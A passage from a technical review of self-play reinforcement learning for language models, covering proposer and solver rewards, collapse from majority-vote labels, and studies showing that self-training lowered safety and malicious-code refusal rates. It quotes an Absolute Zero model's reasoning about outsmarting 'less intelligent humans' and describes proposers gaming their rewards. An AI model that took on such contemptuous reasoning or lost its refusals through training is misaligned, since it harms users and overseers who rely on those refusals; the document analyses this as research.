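$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(\mathrm{Var} - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The variance at a success rate of *s* is *s*(1 − *s*), so the reward peaks at 1 when the solver succeeds half the time. The reward is 0.82 when the solver succeeds a quarter of the time and 0.04 when it always fails.

This reward is grounded, but less firmly than Absolute Zero's. The passage comes from outside the model, but the model infers the answer from it, and no code interpreter catches a misreading. A low success rate would expose some bad questions, but multiple choice makes this check less reliable. Suppose the proposer marks the wrong option as correct on a question so obscure that the solver guesses among the four. The solver will pick that option a quarter of the time, and by the formula above the proposer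 will earn about 0.68 on average.

The documents still helped. These are average scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning, all starting from the 4-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8 |
| R-Zero, which uses majority votes | 39.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 |
| A fixed 32-billion-parameter model as proposer | 43.0 |
| SPICE | 44.9 |

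Liu and colleagues separately ran their own loop, SPICE, with and without documents, and it scored 43.9 with them and 40.7 without. This suggests about a third of SPICE's improvement over the base model depends on the documents. A small model trained as a proposer with access to documents also wrote more useful questions than a fixed model eight times its size.

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to search. Both roles can search English Wikipedia, so a question is hard only if it takes several searches to answer. "Where was the director of this film born?" takes two steps, or hops, one to find the director and one to find the birthplace. The proposer and solver begin as copies of the same instruction-tuned model but train separately. The solver attempts each question five times, and the proposer's reward is highest when exactly one attempt matches the proposer's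 answer.

Repeated searches make each attempt slow, so Yue and colleagues changed how the proposer learns. With ordinary GRPO, the proposer would write four questions from each starting prompt and the solver would try each one four times, for 20 runs including the proposer's own. In Dr. Zero, the proposer writes one question per prompt and the solver tries it five times, for six runs. Dr. Zero then compares the question's reward with those of other questions with the same number of hops. Absolute Zero's separate baselines for each kind of task serve a similar purpose.

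Dr. Zero's main comparison is with Search-R1, a search system trained by reinforcement learning on existing questions and answers. With 3 billion parameters, Dr. Zero averaged 32.6% on seven question-answering tests, and Search-R1 averaged 32.7%. Dr. Zero scored higher on all three tests of one-hop questions and lower on all four tests of multi-hop questions. The same starting model, given retrieved passages but no extra training, scored 27.0%. With 7 billion parameters, Dr. Zero scored 37.2% and Search-R1 scored 38.4%. Dr. Zero's improvement levelled off after two or three rounds.

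Dr. Zero's proposer prompt requires a passage to support every hop, but no separate program enforces this. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that some questions will still have wrong or ambiguous answers.

### The model's own majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dispensed with outside sources altogether. They made two copies of a base model and trained one as proposer (which they call the Challenger) and the other as solver. Each round has three stages:

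1. The proposer trains for five steps to write mathematics problems that divide the solver's answers. The solver's weights stay fixed.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right. The data gate keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining problems, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

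R-Zero's proposer receives a reward of 1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|, where *p̂* is the share of answers that match the most common one. This reward peaks when *p̂* is one half and has the form that Chae and colleagues tried in Absolute Zero. A repetition penalty reduces it if many problems in the same batch use similar wording. Unlike Absolute Zero, R-Zero applies a KL penalty to both roles, with a small coefficient of 0.01.

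Absolute Zero gives its proposer a reward of 0.75 when the solver's success rate is 25%, and R-Zero gives 0.5. The shape of the reward curve matters less than how each system defines success. Absolute Zero compares the solver's answer with Python's result, while R-Zero compares it with the majority vote among the solver's own answers. Suppose the solver gets a problem right a quarter of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. In Absolute Zero, Python identifies the right answer, the proposer receives about 0.75, and the solver learns from its rare successes. In R-Zero, the mistake usually wins the vote. If six or seven of the ten answers contain it, which happens about 40% of the time, the problem passes the data gate and the solver trains towards the mistake. If eight or more contain it, the gate discards the problem as too easy.

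*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) is one of several papers to warn about this. It cites earlier work on "self-consistent illusions", in which a model that supervises itself settles on confidently wrong answers that it cannot detect. A vote will also produce a label for a problem that has no answer. Huang and colleagues expected their data gate to remove many such problems, since ambiguous ones should scatter the solver's answers. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol inspect samples of R-Zero's problems, and it judged 23.5% of those from the first round invalid. They found that the gate increased the share of invalid problems in the training data. This is probably because the solver's answers agree on many of the valid problems, which the gate then rejects as too easy.

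R-Zero nevertheless raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9. With an untrained proposer, the solver reached only 45.0, so training the proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Rewarding the proposer added much less in Absolute Zero, perhaps because its proposer still changes when unrewarded, while R-Zero's untrained proposer stays fixed.

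How these systems compare depends heavily on who runs the tests. On the same seven mathematics tests and the same starting model, Huang and colleagues report 49.9 for R-Zero and 46.4 for Absolute Zero. In Liu and colleagues' own runs, the order is reversed, with scores averaging 45.0 for R-Zero and 46.4 for Absolute Zero. A system's lead of two or three points in one group's table is therefore weak evidence that its design is better.

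#### Where the proposer's reward should peak

Huang and colleagues defend the 50% peak with a result from earlier work. Under certain assumptions, the distance between the current solver and an ideal one is at least

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

where *p* is the success rate and β sets the strength of a penalty in the training objective. This bound is largest at *p* = ½. But it is still three-quarters as large at *p* = ¼, and it is only a lower bound, so it gives little reason to prefer one peak to the other.

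Results conflict on which proposer reward works best. Liu and colleagues tried several in SPICE. Absolute Zero's reward led to averages of 48.2 in mathematics and 30.8 in general reasoning, compared with 50.0 and 33.9 for R-Zero's reward and 50.6 and 35.0 for SPICE's own. Yet Chae and colleagues had found that moving the reward's peak to a success rate of one half slightly hurt Absolute Zero. The difference may come from how reliable the answers are. Python's answers are right, so a problem that the solver rarely gets right is hard. When a model writes the answers, a low success rate may instead mean that the recorded answer is wrong, and a reward that favours low success rates will favour those errors.

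#### Separate weights

Huang and colleagues also tested R-Zero with the same weights for both roles. The best score was 47.3, compared with 49.1 for separate weights, and the share of correct labels in the first round was 63.4%, compared with 71.0%. They suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Shared weights may be less of a problem for Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running Python, because the result doesn't depend on which model wrote the program. Even with separate weights, R-Zero's labels become less accurate over successive rounds, and its scores eventually fall.

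#### Voting on existing problems

Some methods use the majority vote without a proposer. One is EVOL-RL, which Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. It trains on existing mathematics problems with the answers removed, so it is label-free reinforcement learning rather than proposer-solver self-play. It is relevant here because it isolates the effect of the vote from that of a proposer.

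Zhou and colleagues compared it with TTRL, an earlier method that rewards only agreement with the majority. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and tested it on the 2025 edition. The base model was correct on 5.5% of single attempts and solved 30.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. After TTRL, those figures fell to 4.6% and 18.5%. Rewarding agreement had made the solver's answers more alike, so many attempts were less likely to include a correct one. With fewer correct answers, a wrong majority is also harder to outvote.

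EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but gives higher rewards for unusual reasoning. An answer that agrees with the majority receives between 0.5 and 1, and one that disagrees receives between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward is higher if the reasoning differs from that of the other answers. Combined with two further measures to keep the answers varied, this raised the scores to 17.1% and 42.0%. An answer that disagrees with the majority can never receive more than one that agrees, so EVOL-RL still favours a wrong majority, but it keeps alternatives available for later votes.

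### Judges and hints for open-ended tasks

Majority voting only works when a program can compare the answers. Ten good letters of condolence will all be different, so none of them can win a vote. For such tasks, systems usually use a judge model to score each reply instead. A fixed judge limits how far the solver can improve, because the scores provide no training signal once the judge can't distinguish between the solver's replies.

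*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as well as the proposer and solver, each with separate weights. The proposer gets a higher reward when the judge gives the solver's replies low scores, and the solver gets a higher reward when the scores are high. The system then trains on the tasks where the solver's scores vary most.

Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of replies, since learning from its own scores would only reinforce its biases. In each pair, one reply ought to be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's reply should beat the proposer's, since only the solver has trained to answer. In the other, the proposer breaks a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined reply should beat one the solver wrote in a single attempt. Both assumptions are reasonable on average,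 but nothing checks them in a particular case. For example, splitting the task of writing a short poem could easily make the poem worse.

J-Zero, starting from Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, beat the alternatives by an average of 4.2 points on 11 tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three open-ended tests. Its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model already trained to rank replies. So although the paper's title includes "from Zero Data" and the loop adds no new human data, J-Zero starts with far more outside guidance about what a good answer looks like than Absolute Zero does.

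Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use no judge. Their proposer writes a question together with a hint. The solver, which they call the Generator, first answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the solver has seen the hint:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

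Here *q* is the question, *h* the hint, and *a*₁ to *a*_T the tokens of the unaided answer. If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The proposer's reward is δ, minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions.

Suppose the question asks for a week of meals for someone with kidney disease, and the unaided answer includes plenty of bananas. A hint that some patients must limit potassium makes that answer much less likely, so δ is large. For an easy question, the hint adds nothing the solver didn't know, so δ is close to zero. The solver then trains to prefer the answer it gives with the hint to the answer it gave without it, so that it eventually no longer needs hints. It trains only on pairs from the lower half of the range of δ, because larger shifts can make training unstable.

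The obvious weakness is that δ measures how much a hint changes the solver's response, and a false hint can change it as much as a true one. The paper's theoretical guarantee depends on hints usually improving the answers. The proposer and solver have separate weights, and the experiments cover models from the Qwen and Llama families. *G-Zero* reports gains of up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended replies, and 5.21 points on the 2025 mathematics examination. The mathematics result suggests that some hints convey useful habits of reasoning, even though the system never checks an answer.

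### Published work from large laboratories

Several of these systems come from large technology companies, but the experiments are small:

| System | Company involved | Weights | Main starting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose, Solve, Verify | None | Only the solver trains | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, instruction-tuned |
| SPICE | Meta | Shared | Qwen3 4B and 8B, OctoThinker 3B and 8B, all base |
| Dr. Zero | Meta | Separate | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, instruction-tuned |
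| R-Zero | Tencent | Separate | Qwen3 4B and 8B, OctoThinker 3B and 8B, all base |
| EVOL-RL | Tencent | No proposer | Qwen3 4B and 8B, base |
| J-Zero | Google DeepMind, with the university KAIST | Separate | Qwen3 4B and 8B, base |
| G-Zero | None | Separate | Qwen and Llama models |

Meta and Tencent both study self-play, but their papers describe research on small open-weight models rather than the training of a commercial product. The papers don't show whether either company uses self-generated tasks at scale. Laboratories are also extending the method beyond short puzzles. Chu and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Wei and colleagues that applies Absolute Zero's approach to software engineering, checking answers by running code.

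*Propose, Solve, Verify* and *Dr. Zero* start from instruction-tuned models, but their headline results measure only programming and question answering, not whether the trained models still refuse harmful requests.

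## Why self-play training stalls or collapses

Self-play often makes a model worse at the tasks it practises. R-Zero's average mathematics score, for example, rises for three rounds but is far below its starting point by the tenth. This loss of capability differs from a loss of safety alignment, though a careless test could confuse the two. A model that has collapsed into producing nonsense will have a refusal rate of zero and a nearly perfect safe rate, but neither number shows whether training made it more willing to help with harmful requests.

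### Seven configurations of one loop

The most controlled evidence on collapse comes from Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*. They built a loop like Absolute Zero's, using only tasks in which the solver predicts a program's output, and varied three parts of it:

- **The solver's reward.** A grounded reward gives 1 for matching Python's output. A self-consistency reward gives each answer the share of the 16 sampled answers that agree with it, counting itself.
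- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts. Success means matching either the true output or the output that the proposer claimed its program would give.
- **The data gate.** When the gate is on, a program enters the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, the pool takes any response that the system can parse.

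Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on a similar task in a toy language.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
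| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, the choice of reward made little difference while the gate was on. Without the gate, scores fell almost to zero in every run, even when both rewards used the true output, and the models also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code. Most earlier attempts to stabilise self-play adjusted the reward, but Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more. They report only one result per configuration, all from one small model, but the gap between 0.67 and 0.007 is much too large to be noise.

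Surprisingly, even a solver trained on true outputs can collapse. Pu and colleagues attribute this to programs that have no single true output. For instance, Python can list a set of words in a different order each time it runs, so nobody can reliably predict the output of a function that prints one. Once these programs fill the pool, the solver's reward depends largely on luck.

The proposer's reward may have made this worse. As written in the paper, the formula gives the proposer the highest reward for a task that the solver always fails, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for such a task. The formula therefore favors programs with unpredictable outputs. Without its gate, Absolute Zero might collapse more slowly than these runs did.

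The toy language tests the explanation. It has 15 operations on whole numbers, such as ADD and MAX, and every valid expression has exactly one value. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 3), y) is always 9 when x = 1 and y = 9. With no ambiguous programs to fill the pool, the solvers trained on true outputs stayed near the starting score even without the gate. The solvers trained on agreement still got much worse, so something other than ambiguous programs must have caused their decline.

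### The self-consistency trap

A self-consistency reward can reach its maximum when every answer is wrong. Suppose the right output is 10, and the solver's 16 attempts divide like this:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (wrong) | 9 | 0.56 | +0.83 |
| 10 (right) | 5 | 0.31 | −0.73 |
| 12 (wrong) | 2 | 0.13 | −1.90 |

The update makes 14 more likely and 10 less likely, so 14 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in training by majority vote. Eventually all 16 attempts give 14, and each earns a reward of 1 even though the accuracy is 0. Because the rewards are identical, every answer has an advantage of zero, so more training on that question won't correct the mistake.

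Pu and colleagues track this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its self-consistency reward. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps. It stayed near zero when the gate was on and neither reward used the true output.

A wrong majority answer does limited harm early in training because most of the rewards can still be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable verifiers, cites an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start but 92% of the rewards were. For example, if a wrong answer wins with three votes out of 16, and the other 13 answers are also wrong but all different, those 13 correctly earn nothing. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the reward errors across whole batches, rather than on single questions, have a component in common, since errors that point in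 different directions can partly cancel out.

This protection disappears as the solver's answers converge. In one majority-vote run that the survey describes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in around 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that sampling answers in groups of 16 or more brought on the collapse sooner.

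These findings cast some doubt on the claim that a strict gate is enough regardless of the reward. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rewards coming only from the model itself led to collapse by roughly 1,000 steps, even in the most stable settings, so the gate may only delay collapse. The majority-vote method TTRL also lost accuracy, even though all its training problems were valid.

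#### When the proposer knows the right answer

When Pu and colleagues removed the gate and rewarded the solver for agreement among its attempts, the Python runs collapsed faster with a proposer that had access to the true outputs than with one that relied on its own claims. They call this unexpected result the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They think the proposer with access learns to write clean, well-structured programs. The solver's attempts agree more readily on these, so it reaches a unanimous wrong answer sooner.

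This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment, because the gate also restricts training to clean programs, and with the gate on, the same two rewards produced a score of 0.67. Clean programs might speed up a collapse that ambiguous ones have started, but they evidently don't cause one. Another possibility is that this proposer gets the most reward when the solver's answers differ from the truth, so it favors tasks on which those answers agree but are wrong. The effect also may not be general, since in the toy language the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18.

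### A gate that leaks

Any real gate will let some bad tasks through. In the configuration where neither reward used the true output, Pu and colleagues simulated this by admitting a fixed share of the programs that failed the check.

With 5% of the failed programs admitted, the damage was visible only in training. The gap between reward and accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out tasks of the same kind hardly changed (0.668 compared with 0.674). Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. The average over a wider mixture of tests was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. Someone who looked only at this average would have missed that the model in the 40% run had lost almost all its ability at the task it was practising. A steady benchmark average is also weak evidence that training has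 left refusals unchanged.

Self-play tolerates less noise than ordinary RLVR. Earlier theoretical work on fixed sets of problems predicted that training would make a model worse only if the verifier's errors outweighed its correct decisions. The equivalent measure for a gate is the share of valid tasks it admits minus the share of invalid tasks it admits, and by that measure a gate that admits 40% of invalid tasks is still well within the safe range. But in self-play, a bad task that enters the pool also influences what the proposer writes next, so the errors accumulate.

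Pu and colleagues also kept the gate strict for 150 steps before introducing a 5% leak, in case noise was harmful only at the beginning. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. Oddly, the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Individual runs may vary a lot, in which case the exact thresholds are uncertain.

Even with a perfectly strict gate, a model eventually stops improving. When both rewards used true outputs, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver practised on old tasks, and stopped rising after about 440. Late in the strict run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to tasks being the wrong difficulty for the solver. Loosening the gate didn't help, and they suggest occasionally adding outside tasks instead.

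### Invalid questions in R-Zero

Li and colleagues found that valid questions in R-Zero fell from 76.5% of a 200-question sample in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's gate lowered the fifth-round figure further, to 27.64%.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harm the solver by training it on two versions of the same dataset. The original version had 766 valid questions and 507 invalid ones. In the other version, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions while changing their difficulty as little as possible. Training on the original version barely raised the solver's average score on seven mathematics tests, from 46.17 to 46.54, while training on the repaired version raised it to 49.91.

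Invalid questions are only part of the explanation. R-Zero's score peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, even though 49.0% of the questions in round ten were valid, more than in round five. The labels had deteriorated much further, with the majority vote right on only 2.06% of the valid questions that had a verified answer. This looks like the self-consistency trap operating even on valid questions.

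Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reply "INVALID" to a flawed question. It then uses the solver's verdicts to adjust the proposer's reward and filter the training data. From round four onwards, at least 94.5% of the proposed questions were valid, and the score was highest in round ten, at 51.92. R-Quest is less self-sufficient than R-Zero, because GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the questions for the initial training. But its success suggests that ten rounds of self-play needn't end in collapse.

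### The same question in different words

A proposer can also find one type of question that earns a good reward and keep asking it. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) sorted generated questions into 128 clusters based on an existing collection of mathematics problems. The base model's questions fell into 89 clusters, but only 65 after R-Zero training. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of them asked for the smallest *n* that makes 1 + *x* + … + *x*ⁿ divisible by another polynomial, such as *x*⁴ + 1.

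R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because it compares only wording. Li and colleagues found that it split the most common type of fifth-round question into 22 groups, which weakened the penalty. Over five rounds, the five most common types grew from 17% of the training questions to 69%. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion" and points out that old types of question can return in later rounds because the penalty doesn't compare new questions with those from earlier rounds.

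Mishra's alternative, Prism, rewards the proposer more for questions from neglected clusters. Its questions covered 107 clusters, but the solver's accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose only from 79.60% to 81.02%, which is about seven more correct answers. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that variety matters less than validity. R-Quest's score fell only slightly when they removed its check for repeated questions, but collapsed in later rounds when they removed its check for invalid ones. Making the repetition check stricter lowered the score, perhaps because it rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

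### Valid problems that teach nothing

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proposer can go wrong even with a perfect verifier. The solver tried to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one as practice.

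When the proposer was rewarded only for difficulty, it learned to write long, convoluted theorems whose conclusions were strings of alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the original theorems had conclusions of this form, but over 80% of the proposer's eventually did. The solver could prove many of these, which gave it more material to train on, but it made less progress on the original theorems.

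Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, in which a frozen copy of the model gives lower scores to proposed theorems that are irrelevant or needlessly complicated. Extrapolating from a fitted curve, they estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the target theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, which is a small difference. The effect was clearer when the proposer never saw the target theorems, since self-play then did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

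Lean can check a proof of a convoluted theorem as reliably as any other, so a gate like the one in *Survive or Collapse* would not reject a problem for being convoluted. Filtering out invalid tasks can prevent a collapse, but the remaining tasks may still be useless.

The solver can also cause the proposer to stop improving. Under one common reinforcement learning algorithm, the solver's attempts at each problem became almost identical, so they either all succeeded or all failed, and the proposer got no reward in either case. Freezing the proposer avoided convoluted theorems, but the solver soon mastered everything the proposer could generate.

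### Updating with nothing left to learn

Yue and colleagues report that Dr. Zero's solver peaked within about 50 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model's average then rose only from 36.6% after the first round to 37.2% after the second, and fell to 36.0% after the third. Some of the instability came from a mismatch in how the system recorded tokens across several searches, so running out of useful questions doesn't fully explain it. The plateau doesn't always come so soon. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to models that interpret images, reports that accuracy was still improving in the fifth round.

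A model that has stopped learning does not stop changing. As long as some of its answers differ from the majority, GRPO will compute advantages and update the weights. Wang and colleagues argue that this is how a plateau turns into a decline, and propose a way to detect it. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

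$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

Here *D*_t is the text from round *t*, and ℓ̄ is its average negative log-probability per token under the model fitted to round *t* − 1. Wang and colleagues call *C*_t the *learnable information gain*. If the old text costs 1.2 per token and the new text costs 1.5, the gain is 0.3. If the new text is just as predictable as the old, the gain is zero. For a model that fits the previous round exactly, the gain is

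$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

where *P*_t is the distribution of text in round *t* and *H* is entropy, a measure of how varied that text is.

In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round three. Accuracy peaked at 42.99% in round four and fell to 28.93% by round fifteen. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the model found about half as many different correct solutions per problem. Absolute Zero's trained models showed no statistically significant loss of this kind. Wang and colleagues compare the late rounds to self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own most confident answers and gradually loses the alternatives.

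One recommended rule is to stop training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. Across six methods, this raised average accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%, within a point of the best checkpoint chosen with hindsight. The rule works well, at least on these small models.

It is less convincing as a measure of what is learnable. Unfamiliar nonsense is hard to predict, so it would count as a gain. A round of new but less varied questions could score zero, because the fall in entropy would cancel out the novelty. Liu and colleagues, who used one-way functions to explain self-play, come closer to measuring learnability by estimating how much reusable structure a model has to absorb to predict the data, separately from what remains unpredictable. When they ran self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task, the amount of structure fluctuated sharply from round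 to round instead of growing. They caution that the measure is new, and that not all the structure it detects will help a model solve problems.

These checks, from running a program in Python to measuring information gain, apply only to the training tasks and don't test how the updated model responds to other requests. If practising on harmless sorting functions made a model more willing to write malware, the functions would still pass. A run could have valid, varied tasks and rising scores while the model's refusal rate fell.

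## The case that self-training weakens refusal

Shao, Ren and colleagues argue in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that a model training on its own tasks will gradually stop refusing harmful requests, even if every task is harmless and nobody is trying to corrupt it. They call this kind of failure misevolution and distinguish it from two more familiar problems. In a jailbreak, an outsider writes a prompt that gets around a finished model's refusals. In ordinary fine-tuning, people choose the training data, so they can inspect it or mix in examples of refusal. In self-training, the model generates the data as it trains, so developers have less control over it, and any damage is a side effect of routine improvement.

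### Why refusal might wear away

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) note in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* that current methods reward only task performance, on the assumption that safety will survive. If an update happens to make refusal less likely, no later reward corrects it.

A second argument is that refusal is fragile. Developers usually add it after pretraining, and Shao and colleagues suggest that it may be too shallow to survive much further training. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work which found that the weight changes behind safe behaviour lie in a low-rank subspace, meaning a few of the many directions in which the weights can move. On this account, continued training easily disturbs those directions, and refusal deteriorates sooner than the model's other skills.

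The survey also cites a "safety tax", the finding that safety training makes models somewhat worse at reasoning. If safety and reasoning compete, training that rewards reasoning will tend to weaken refusal. The survey calls this "alignment erosion" and considers it a structural consequence of unconstrained self-evolution rather than a fault in particular systems.

If updates only disturb refusal at random, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests can get worse but has almost no room to improve, while a model with a safe rate of 64% should sometimes get safer. If reasoning competes with refusal instead, the safe rate should fall from any starting point. That competition would have to be indirect, though, because none of the puzzles in Absolute Zero calls for a refusal.

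The survey's conclusion is also stronger than its premises. Without a reward for refusal, nothing in training protects it, but that doesn't show that training will destroy it. Absolute Zero doesn't reward good French either, and a model might well keep its French through training. Experiments are needed to determine whether refusal survives.

### The "uh-oh moment"

The worry about self-play began when Zhao and colleagues, while training Llama 3.1 8B with Absolute Zero, noticed reasoning that they called an "uh-oh moment". At step 132, the model was acting as proposer and set out to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

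The prompt explains most of this apparent contempt for people. It instructs the proposer to write a program whose behaviour a "test subject" will struggle to work out, describes the exercise as an I.Q. test, and lists difficulty among the criteria. The proposer also receives a higher reward when the solver usually fails. A model that restated these instructions with some bluster would write something similar. Only the remark about less intelligent humans has no obvious source in the prompt.

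The transcript is very weak evidence that training made the model less safe. Absolute Zero collects 64 proposals of each of its three kinds at every step, so the model had written about 25,000 by step 132. Zhao and colleagues mention "several instances" of worrying reasoning but print only this one. They give no count and no comparison with the model before training, which might have written such things just as often. The model also had nothing to refuse, because no one made a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that systems like theirs still need oversight, and they say they did not address how to manage such systems safely.

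### Four Absolute Zero models, before and after

Shao and colleagues made the comparison that the transcript lacks. They ran the same safety tests on four models that Zhao and colleagues had trained and released, and on the models those four started from. The requests were direct, with no jailbreak. On the three general tests, the models always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so repeating a test would produce the same replies.

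The first three results columns show safe rates and the last shows refusal rates, all in per cent. Only the two coding models were tested on RedCode-Gen.

| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) | RedCode-Gen (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
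| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The average loss was about 6 points on HarmBench, 9 on HEx-PHI and 7 on SALAD-Bench. The change on RedCode-Gen was much larger. The 7B coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before training and one afterwards. The 14B coding model went from 52 refusals to eight.

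Shao and colleagues also looked through the problems and solutions that the 7B coding model generated during self-play. They found ordinary coding tasks and nothing explicitly harmful, so the model had not simply learned from bad examples. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered part of the loss in one model. The paper also reports similar declines in agents that only accumulated notes from past tasks, with no change to their weights.

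#### Whether the falls could be chance

Some of these differences are small for the number of requests. Take the 7B base model's fall on HarmBench, from 64.0% to 59.5%. If the two scores came from separate samples of 400 requests, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from sample to sample, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.640 \times 0.360}{400} + \frac{0.595 \times 0.405}{400}} \approx 0.034$$

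or 3.4 percentage points. The fall of 4.5 points is about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, nearly one time in five. The same model's fall on HEx-PHI is only 0.7 standard errors.

This calculation probably overestimates the uncertainty. Both models answered the same 400 requests, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. If the judge's verdict changed on only 60 requests, with 39 replies becoming harmful and 21 becoming harmless, the fall would still be 4.5 points, but it would equal 2.3 standard errors. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

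The four trained models give more harmful replies to questions like those in SALAD-Bench than their starting models did, and the differences are too large to be sampling error. The benchmark has about 21,300 questions, so the standard error is only around 0.4 points, and the smallest of the four falls in score, 5.7 points, is about 13 standard errors. Many of the questions probably resemble one another, but even if they were worth only a tenth as many independent questions, the smallest fall would still be about four standard errors.

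Each model in the table comes from a single training run, so testing it on more questions would not reveal what would happen if someone repeated the training. The 14 comparisons count as only four cases, because one model's scores on different tests tend to move together. If self-play were equally likely to raise or lower a model's safety, all four models would get worse one time in 16.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues trained the two 7B models themselves for 200 steps, following the official Absolute Zero code, and measured the safe rate on HarmBench every ten steps. A smoothed curve through the measurements slopes downwards for both models. The individual measurements are too noisy to compare, with a standard error of about 2.4 points each, but the overall decline suggests that the released models' results were not just due to chance.

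*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that change their notes and tools instead of their weights, criticises Shao and colleagues for comparing total scores without tracing individual failures to self-evolution. It argues that the failures might come from chance or another cause. Chance is a poor explanation of the SALAD-Bench results, but the objection about other causes is stronger. A before-and-after comparison shows that training changed the model, but not whether the self-written tasks, the reinforcement learning or simply more training was responsible.

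#### What a base model has to lose

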